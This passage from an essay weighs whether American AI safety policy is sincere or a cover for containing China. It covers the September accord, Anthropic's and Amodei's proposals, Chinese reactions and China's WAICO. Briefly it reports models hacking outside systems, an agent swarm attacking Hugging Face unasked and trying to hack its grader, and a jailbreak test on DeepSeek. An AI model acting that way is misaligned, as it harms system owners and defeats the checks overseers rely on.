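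The withdrawal is still fairly good evidence that some officials feared cyberattacks, because they took a product used by millions off the market and unsettled investors in an industry they had promised to protect. It is not evidence that they feared human extinction, and it doesn't show whether they would have acted against a model that only Americans could use.

### The September accord

Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists terms including independent audits and protection against models unintentionally getting into systems. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Congress might later write into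 law.

The companies have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will set up controls on their models. By 31 January 2027 they are supposed to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The reported terms include no penalty for a company that hires a lenient auditor or misses a date.

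According to the White House, the accord's controls should monitor models' "alignment" and ensure that they do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". This risk is a modest version of loss of control, and the concern followed several incidents in which companies' models had hacked into outside systems. A year earlier Michael Kratsios had told the Security Council that existential risk was an ideological fixation, but his colleagues now wanted auditors to check whether American models were doing things nobody had asked for. No Chinese company signed the accord, so it does not directly restrain China.

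The accord also gave the companies a good deal in return. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres the same day, and his new AI task force is meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Zachary Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signing came five weeks before the midterm elections, when many voters were angry about AI. A president who wanted to reassure those voters without demanding much of the companies would have had reason to support the accord, whether or not he thought AI was dangerous.

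### Weak limits and the fear of losing to China

A sceptic can fairly say that voluntary promises don't prove a government is sincere. In Quek's experiments, most kinds of signal were convincing only when they required a large sacrifice, and a company could follow the June order or the accord without giving up much. An insincere government might welcome such promises, since it could point to them when foreigners accused it of hypocrisy.

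The binding measures deserve more weight. A short-lived restriction can still be sincere, since a government may lift it once the problem is fixed. In Anthropic's case, the government lifted the ban after the company had blocked the reported method. A better criticism is that the flaw may never have justified a ban. California's law has lasted longer and is more plainly about catastrophe, but the legislators who passed it have no say over chip exports. The law therefore weakens sweeping claims about "the West" but reveals little about the White House.

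Opponents often argue that these limits would hand China the lead. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, argued that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Figures in a Lawfare article make the commercial worry plausible. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese models that anyone can download rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. A foreign bank that lost access to Fable overnight might well prefer a model that no government can switch off.

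The argument is weaker against a short review before release. A company can keep working on its next model while officials test the last one, so a 30-day wait delays sales by up to a month but need not slow research. AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, objects more broadly that licensing would end up protecting established companies from new ones. That would be a real drawback regardless of competition with China.

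In these debates, American politicians have used the rivalry with China as a reason to weaken safety rules. The containment reading's fourth claim is the reverse, that safety is the excuse for holding China back. An official who cared only about winning would have welcomed the end of Biden's order and opposed the 90-day review, as Trump did.

Trump's retreat from 90 days to 30 also fits Ding Di's prediction that Washington will choose advantage over safety when the two conflict. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos, ten days after he signed the shorter version, fits it less well, because officials imposed the ban knowing it would help Anthropic's competitors, some of them Chinese.

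## Safety advocates who also want to keep China behind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to slow down because he thinks their systems could soon cause a catastrophe. He also wants the United States to hold back Chinese AI. Raimondo and Schumer kept AI safety fairly separate from holding back China, and Trump's officials have mostly pursued the China goal without the safety one. Amodei and Anthropic combine both in one plan, so their writings are the best evidence for the view that AI safety serves to contain China.

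### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China. In the one Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened its chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies "set the rules and norms around AI". In the other, the United States has let the controls weaken, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

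Most of the paper's reasons concern misuse by the Chinese Communist Party rather than accidents. Anthropic fears that the party could use AI to repress people with fewer human enforcers, strengthen its army and hack foreign infrastructure. The paper's shorter argument about safety is that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

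Anthropic also considers Chinese laboratories less careful. It says only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

A Chinese laboratory could answer this criticism by improving its safeguards, but under Anthropic's proposals it would still get no chips. The paper recommends closing loopholes in the chip controls, exporting more American AI and stopping "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. None of these measures would require American companies to run safety tests. In Anthropic's preferred future, Chinese companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". That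 would reduce both the number of people using models with weak safeguards and the number of companies competing with Anthropic.

Anthropic had held this position for some time. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American side at the Geneva talks in 2024 and had worked on the chip controls, later joined the company. Testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said advanced chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant factor within American control that could help the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that the company asked for tighter controls again in July.

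Chhabra also told the senators that since September 2025 Anthropic had refused to serve companies with majority owners in China, wherever the companies were based. Turning away customers costs Anthropic money, so the policy is credible evidence that it wants to keep American AI out of Chinese hands. But somebody could want that without fearing that AI will escape human control.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

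In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. The first is that AI has been doing more of the work of building its successors since about the summer, so its abilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

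Neither reason depends on China, and neither does the first of the essay's three steps, in which each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whatever its competitors did. In the second step, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. In the third, those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and check that they comply. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would let researchers study today's models and learn how to make AI safer. He saw little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

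Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's AI slowdown plan includes curbs on China because he thinks a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, from being sold to China. He also wants it to stop chip smuggling and limit Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that such measures would hold China back enough to give America a much wider lead over the next three to five years, when he expects AI to matter most in geopolitics.

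Yet Amodei also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". A swarm from a careless Chinese laboratory could do as much damage as one from an American laboratory, so a slowdown in the democracies alone would only postpone the danger. The day after the essay came out, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

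### What a lead can buy

If Chinese laboratories keep advancing at the same speed, each month of delay in America shortens the American lead by a month. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants could use up that entire lead, though a lead of 12 to 24 months would be roughly long enough.

This works only if Washington is willing to let its lead shrink, because a government that built up a lead of 18 months and then refused to give up any of it would have gained no time for safety research. Amodei says that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, which is possible if chip controls slow China by as much as pacing slows America. China would then be slowing down without having agreed to anything. Nothing in the plan obliges a future president to use a wider lead for caution. Trump responded to the essay by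 saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories stay close partly by distilling American models, slower progress in America would leave them with less to copy. America might then be able to slow down alone and keep most of its lead, so it would have less need to widen that lead first. *America First*, a Substack article, raises the possibility of a unilateral slowdown on the grounds that only the United States can produce a frontier model.

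Other AI safety advocates have made arguments similar to Amodei's. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness" (2024), argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". He thought the greatest danger would come from a close race in which each side abandoned caution for fear of the other. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends that America keep its advantage in computing power for as long as possible and protect its secrets from Chinese spies. The blog does not sell AI models, so protecting sales cannot be the only reason people hold this view.

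### How a wider lead looks from Beijing

Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to be a "powerful deterrent to aggression", but to Beijing the same advantage would look like the power to coerce. Anthropic writes that the lead would give Washington leverage over trade and strategic competition as well as AI governance, so Chinese officials could reasonably see it as a threat.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he points out that China might react to the advantage Amodei wants by spending more on AI, trying harder to steal American models, or skipping safety tests to catch up. Any of these would make the race more dangerous, which is the security dilemma that Jervis described. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. It says AI may become powerful enough to outweigh everything else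 in a country's strength and may also escape human control, yet it assumes that the United States would still control it.

Amodei could reply that China is already trying to catch up as fast as it can, so a wider lead would barely change its behaviour. This is plausible for spending on chips, but less so for safety. A government that expected to be at a rival's mercy within three years would probably tolerate risks it would otherwise avoid.

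Anthropic also claims that talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. The history of nuclear weapons offers little support for this. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy but would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

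The same history gives more support to Amodei's position on chips. America and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout those years, and the two sides still reached agreements. Chip controls therefore do not rule out a deal on AI safety, though they may make one harder to reach.

### What the Chinese government said

The foreign ministry's reply to the essay, which Guo Jiakun gave on 14 September, reads differently in English and Chinese. In Xinhua's English report, Guo condemns "fear-mongering", which sounds as if he is dismissing warnings about AI. His Chinese words, as reported by the state broadcaster CCTV, are closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". CCTV also said the reporter had asked about American AI companies describing Chinese AI as a threat to the United States. Guo was therefore objecting mainly to warnings about China,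 which is easier to reconcile with his call the next day for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control".

The commerce ministry probably said nothing about Amodei, though reports differ. Stan, citing Global Times, writes that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony. But Global Times says the ministry made its remarks a few days before the essay appeared, and that they were about American accusations of distillation. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News also links the remarks to those accusations, which the FBI and two other American agencies had made that week.

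### Quotation and inference in the Chinese press

The state-run newspaper Global Times published the harshest reply, a 13 September editorial that accused America's "tech right" of producing a Cold War script. It accepted that rapid AI progress had created a danger of losing control, and called this a problem for all humanity. But it said Amodei's real purpose was to contain China and preserve Washington's hegemony. It compared the essay to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group.

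Global Times then published a longer report with comments from three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who follows telecommunications policy, said it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the future of civilisation.

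| Chinese claim | Who made it | How well it fits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei wants to deny China chips and widen America's lead | Editorial, Xiang | Accurate, since he says so himself |
| He would first hold China back, then seek a joint slowdown on conditions | Editorial | Mostly accurate, though he says his steps need not follow a strict order |
| He said China had "by far the most advanced AI capabilities" | Global Times report | Misleadingly cut, since he meant the most advanced of any autocracy |
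| He wants to exclude China from global AI governance | Editorial | An inference that his third step contradicts |
| He wants to protect Anthropic's business | Xiao | An inference from a real commercial interest |
| The essay serves Washington's hegemony | Editorial | Treats a company as the state |

The claim about exclusion is partly true. Amodei would include China in the third step, but companies and governments in democracies would already have agreed on standards in the second. A Chinese official who cared about discourse power could object that China would again be joining a process others had designed.

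Western critics share Xiao's suspicion about money. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it down. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but doubts that the industry should police itself.

Commercial interest helps explain why the proposals suit Anthropic so well, but it poorly explains how the concern began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he had a company or any Chinese competitors. Liu himself warned that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously.

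The editorial's last claim is the weakest, because the American government and Anthropic were often at odds. Three months earlier the Commerce Department had forced the company to withdraw two models, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The company and the government are closer on chips. Chhabra moved from one to the other, and in November the Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, as Amodei had asked in September. But many people in Washington had wanted that rule, so it is weak evidence of Amodei's influence. When he advised slowing down, the president rejected the advice within days.

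### Whether both American camps share one aim

Global Times soon extended the accusation to the essay's American opponents. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted experts who said that people on both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and preserve American hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

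Both camps want America to stay ahead. Bessent and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said so that week, and so did Amodei. But the camps disagree about what America should give up for safety. Johnson said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", as Transformer reported.

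Some of Amodei's American critics even thought his plan would help Beijing. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. An earlier opinion article in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, accused Anthropic of using the threat from China as an excuse for regulations that would entrench its own position. This was almost the reverse of the Global Times view that Anthropic used safety as a cover for containing China. Anthropic states both aims openly, so neither outlet could show from the company's writings that one was a cover for the other.

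Amodei probably wants both to contain China and to prevent catastrophe, because his plan includes measures suited to each aim. Its outside evaluators and speed limits burden American companies, so someone who cared only about containing China would drop them and keep the chip controls. Someone concerned only with catastrophe would keep the evaluators and speed limits, but might offer China access to chips in negotiations.

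Ma's prediction is still a fair challenge. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, but that does not by itself slow anything down. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. It would be more convincing if Anthropic could point to a specific date when it held back a finished model while competitors were releasing theirs.

### What China would get from a deal

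Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, raised a practical problem. If Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Amodei's November sequel gives only part of an answer. He still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he praised the White House for agreeing to an incident hotline with Beijing. By keeping the controls, he ruled out America's most obvious concession, which leaves the slowdown itself. He proposed American legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. China would benefit from any such delay without signing anything. The wait would also fit within a lead of several months, so Congress could impose it without an agreement.

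But in the same sequel Amodei called a full pause in AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. That condition seems unlikely to be met, so his support commits him to very little, but Beijing could test him by proposing inspections that would cover both countries.

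China would have good reason to dislike a freeze, because it would keep Chinese laboratories behind for as long as it lasted. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Such a ceiling would suit Chinese companies better if they joined, because they could keep advancing until they reached the limit while the American leaders waited there. An American who accepted those terms would be giving up part of the lead for safety, which would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than supporting a freeze.

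### Advocates who seek agreement with China

Many Western scientists who fear an AI catastrophe have worked with Chinese colleagues instead of proposing to outpace them. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell.

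At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for research into ways for states to verify one another's claims about AI safety. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

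The red lines would apply equally to laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou. They would make sense even if either country had no AI industry, and they do not depend on which one leads. They therefore pass most of the tests that Amodei's chip proposals fail. Signing them was fairly easy, though, because scientists cannot bind their governments. Signing is also not evidence of a scientist's opinion of chip controls, and a Western scientist could support both.

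An American politician takes more of a risk by appearing with Chinese experts, because both parties are competing to sound tough on China. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with Xue Lan and Yi Zeng in 2026. A politician who saw safety only as a tool against China would have had little reason to give two prominent Chinese experts a platform in Washington.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies also asked for an international approach in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", from which Amodei's essay took its theme. According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 of them called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Many such employees own shares in their companies, so what they asked for might cost them money. But the letter asked for the means to slow down later,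 which is a smaller sacrifice than slowing down now.

IFP wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in America, so its proposals, like Amodei's, combine safety with American strength. The verification work would help both governments whatever their motives. For example, Beijing would not need to decide whether Amodei meant what he wrote if Chinese inspectors could confirm that American laboratories had slowed down.

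## China's own bid to write AI rules

Chinese leaders wanted a larger part in writing the world's technology rules long before Anthropic proposed that democracies should write them. In October 2015 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for China to have more "institutional discourse power" in global economic governance. A year later Xi Jinping told the Politburo to increase China's "international discourse power and rule-making power" in cyberspace more quickly. Xi was about as frank as Gina Raimondo about wanting to write the rules, but he did not name a country that should write fewer of them.

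Chinese planners soon applied the idea to AI. In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted Chinese companies to lead or take part in writing international standards and use those standards to help sell their products abroad. In 2024, four government departments set a target of leading or helping to write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. The target is modest compared with the about 470 AI standards that the ITU alone has published or is developing.

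### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China uses milder language with foreign governments. Xi announced its main statement to them, the Global AI Governance Initiative, on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before, and the Bletchley summit was two weeks away. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the Initiative drew up "blueprints" for international rule-making, according to Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023). Within a week, China's ambassador sent it to the UN secretary-general (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

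China probably timed the Initiative deliberately, at least in relation to Bletchley. Chinese officials arrived there with a published position of their own, so they did not seem to have come only to sign a British text. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reported that in the week of the summit, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration suggested at a meeting on cybersecurity standards that the Initiative should guide how China develops them.

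The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains 11 suggestions. Several would fit into a Western document, including privacy, non-discrimination and models whose decisions people can explain. Others reflect China's concerns. All countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Companies selling AI abroad should obey the buyer's laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". China also opposed exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, of which American chip controls are the obvious example.

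The Initiative deals briefly with catastrophic risk. In it, China called for governments to test AI according to its level of risk, keep it under human control and prevent terrorists from misusing it. China also wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice, and supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. The Initiative sets no deadlines and is not binding.

### The 13-point plan

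Premier Li Qiang presented a longer document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes it as reflecting China's ambition to shape global AI governance. ANSI has a professional interest in such ambitions because it runs the secretariat of the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

Most of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about spreading AI. Its 13 points include data centres, open-source software, shared data sets, clean energy and AI in hospitals and schools. Only one point is mainly about safety. In it, China asks for risk assessments, emergency responses and shared information about threats, but does not mention weapons of mass destruction.

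In the point on standards, China supports the ITU, ISO and IEC, where it already has a vote. Elsewhere it calls for a unified system of standards for computing power and for common measures of how much energy and water AI uses. These are ordinary technical subjects, though a company with efficient chips would gain from the common measures.

The twelfth point, on helping developing countries, contains the proposal with the most potential to spread Chinese rules. China suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which would let one country accept another's test results. If Laos accepted Chinese results, for example, a chatbot that had passed in China could go on sale in Laos without a second test. But Chinese tests also cover political content, so Lao users might get a chatbot that avoids subjects the Chinese government dislikes. China did not specify whose tests would count,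 and Laos could in principle require its own tests as well.

### Two resolutions at the UN

In the Action Plan, China also calls the UN the "main channel" for this work. China had good reason to favor the UN, since it and the United States had each got an AI resolution through the General Assembly in 2024. The American one, adopted in March, was on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Chinese one, adopted in July, was on helping countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Both resolutions passed by consensus, are non-binding and leave out military AI.

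Each government wrote its own priorities into its UN resolution. The American resolution called on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese one called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which suits a country facing chip controls. Yet China was among the more than 120 co-sponsors of the American text. The United States supported the Chinese one after negotiating over its wording, and an American spokesman said the result furthered Washington's own approach. If either government had believed that only one of them could write the rules, it would have had good reason to demand a vote on the other's resolution.

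China followed up with practical help. According to Basu, China and Zambia chair a Group of Friends for cooperation on building AI capacity, which has 80 member countries and UN bodies and holds seminars and other events. A diplomat from a small ministry may first learn about AI regulation at one of these seminars. That gives China influence over how governments understand the subject before they negotiate about it, which is a form of what Chinese scholars call discourse power.

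In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and to hold a regular Global Dialogue between governments. China had backed both in its Action Plan a month earlier. The United States has since rejected UN-led governance of AI, which leaves China with less competition at the UN.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On the day he presented the plan, Li Qiang also proposed that China set up a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably in Shanghai, Geopolitechs reported. Ma Zhaoxu, of China's foreign ministry, said that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

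Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries, plus Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

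The agreement describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). A Council of member states makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* adds that the Council may admit observers, and calls the organisation a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI for developing countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists functions including harmonising technical standards, making different AI products work together and supporting open-source software. The RCC is a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, six of whose countries were founders of WAICO.

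It is unclear how much power WAICO will have to set rules. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, considers whether it could adopt binding principles without negotiating a new treaty, and suggests that the UN could hardly ignore WAICO if it did. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with its members before taking them to the UN. Veronika Blablová, quoted by CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, doubts that norm-setting is the right starting point for understanding WAICO.

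Recent Chinese statements lend Blablová some support. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He said nothing about drafting guidelines, which Ma had put first a year earlier. Training and equipment are easier to agree on than rules, and they are what most members want.

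WAICO was still being set up at the end of November. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Guo said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the state broadcaster Vesti.

China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance and often criticises smaller groups that work outside it, but it has founded WAICO, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as outside the UN system. Countries that join later will find the agreement already written and the headquarters already in Shanghai, much as the members of the G7's Friends Group found a finished code. A Chinese official could fairly answer that WAICO, unlike the G7, will let later joiners become full members.

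### The two bids compared

| | United States and its allies | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who should write the rules | Democracies together under Biden, mainly America under Trump | Governments, through the UN and WAICO |
| Who may join | Depends on the group: shared values, a testing body or trusted supply chains | Any state that accepts WAICO's founding agreement |
| Which harms count as safety | Bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with human rights abuses under Biden | Loss of control, misuse by terrorists, and threats to social order and the state |
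| What technology goes with the rules | Chips, cloud services and mostly closed models | Network equipment, computing power, downloadable models and training |

China's membership test is more generous than the Council of Europe's. In the preamble to its AI convention, the Council of Europe (2024) extends cooperation to other states that share its values, whereas China does not ask about elections or human rights. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, describes WAICO as open to every state that accepts its principles. At least one important exception is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. China does not accept that Taiwan is a state and would almost certainly keep it out.

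China's and the West's proposals differ more on sovereignty than on membership. Much of China's bid is defensive, because a rule that companies must obey local law protects Chinese censorship from foreign criticism without requiring other countries to censor. A Chinese company in Nairobi, for example, would follow Kenyan law. Many governments would prefer this to American or European officials telling them how to regulate. But the rule is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because somebody might use AI to design a pathogen in a country that insists on regulating AI in its own way.

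The two sides also define safety differently. Chinese regulators require models to uphold core socialist values, and the Initiative's clause about "social order" extends that concern internationally. A foreign chatbot that helped Chinese dissidents organise could violate the clause. American governments have also put political conditions into AI rules. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only "ideologically neutral" language models, which ruled out models that favour diversity policies. But that order covers government purchases, while China's rules cover chatbots offered to the public.

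Both countries expect their technology to carry influence. In July 2026, China published a further plan for sharing data, computing power, open-source software and applications, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). China has also opened an AI centre in Shanghai for the BRICS group of emerging economies and another with Laos. Basu warns that a Chinese model might censor discussion of the right to protest wherever people use it.

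That risk is smaller for a model that users can download and change. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original had avoided. Customers of a closed American model cannot do this because the developer keeps the weights, and the developer can also change the model's limits at any time. But most ministries lack the staff to retrain a large model, so many will probably use a Chinese one without changing it.

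### How developing countries have responded

Many developing countries welcomed the Chinese offer without siding with China. At the UN in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries that works with China. Its representative said these countries must take full part in shaping AI governance, on the basis of sovereignty, fairness and transparency, according to a Xinhua report carried by Huanqiu. The wording is close to China's, but developing countries would have reason to use it even without China's influence.

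In May 2026 Basu found that developing countries had not endorsed China's proposed organisation. The signing two months later made that finding out of date. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution on global AI, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative. Guterres added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. He was criticising American dominance, but the criticism would apply equally to an organisation that one large member controlled.

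Still, 38 countries are only about a fifth of the UN's members, and most of the G77 had not signed by November. The Global Partnership has 46 member countries and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups, and Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and America's Pax Silica. These governments are taking what is useful from each power, as Basu expected.

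India has been more cautious. It did not join WAICO, and Ludovika suggests that Pakistan's membership was one reason. India is also not listed among the nine countries whose leaders issued a declaration on AI through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group it belongs to (the text is in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). But India drafted a proposal on AI with China at the ITU, so it seems to object to particular groups and members rather than to all cooperation with Beijing.

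Signing an agreement is also easy. WAICO's members have not yet had to pay for a programme they disliked or vote for a standard that hurt their own companies. CEIAS judged that China's bid to lead on AI governance was still "more aspirational than impactful", but urged Europe to watch which countries followed Serbia. Whether members write WAICO's guidelines into their own laws will be a better measure of China's influence than the number of signatures.

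### What follows from the symmetry

China's ambition to write AI rules does not invalidate its complaints, though Western officials sometimes treat it as a sufficient answer to them. A government that uses standards to gain power may be especially good at noticing when another does the same. If Washington wants to keep China out of a group, China founding its own groups does not change that.

China's own bid to write AI rules weakens the common inference that a country's wish to lead shows that its safety concerns are a cover. Lu Chuanying and colleagues implied this about Britain and its safety summit. By the same reasoning, China's calls for human control of AI must be a cover too. Most people who see Western AI safety efforts as a way to contain China would reject that conclusion, so they need to either give up the inference or explain why it applies only to the West.

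One possible explanation is that China wants a share in writing the rules, while America wants to write them all. China's membership rules and its support for the UN are evidence for this. Xi's 2016 call for more Chinese rule-making power is consistent with it, since a country can gain power and still leave some to others. If so, America's ambition is greater, but its fear could still be correct.

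Another explanation is that China is a latecomer protecting itself from rules that others wrote. This is often true, and it makes China's ambition easier to sympathise with. But this explanation too is about fairness, so it does not help anyone tell whether the people who wrote the earlier rules were afraid.

Basu argues that Beijing wants global norms to mirror the party's authoritarian ones, and CEIAS thinks China built WAICO to make an alternative to "rights-based" governance seem normal. Both may be right, but a Western writer who concluded from this that Xi's warnings about loss of control must be empty would repeat the Shanghai report's mistake.

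The comparison also supports the guess, used in the earlier numerical example, that even a sincere government would probably give a speech about writing the rules. China, the United States, Britain and the EU have all sought a leading role, though they differ greatly in how much they say about catastrophe.

### Whether China's concern passes the same tests

China formally includes its rival. The United States could join WAICO if it accepted the founding agreement, and it already has a seat at the UN. But an invitation is weak evidence of openness when the host expects a refusal, and by July 2026 nobody in Beijing could have expected Donald Trump to join a world AI organisation in Shanghai. Rishi Sunak's invitation to China was stronger evidence because China was likely to accept.

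Some of China's proposals would make sense even if America had no AI industry. People would still need to keep control of Chinese models, and terrorists could still misuse them. But the complaints about monopolies and supply chains would be mostly irrelevant. As with American policy, the same document contains both kinds of proposal.

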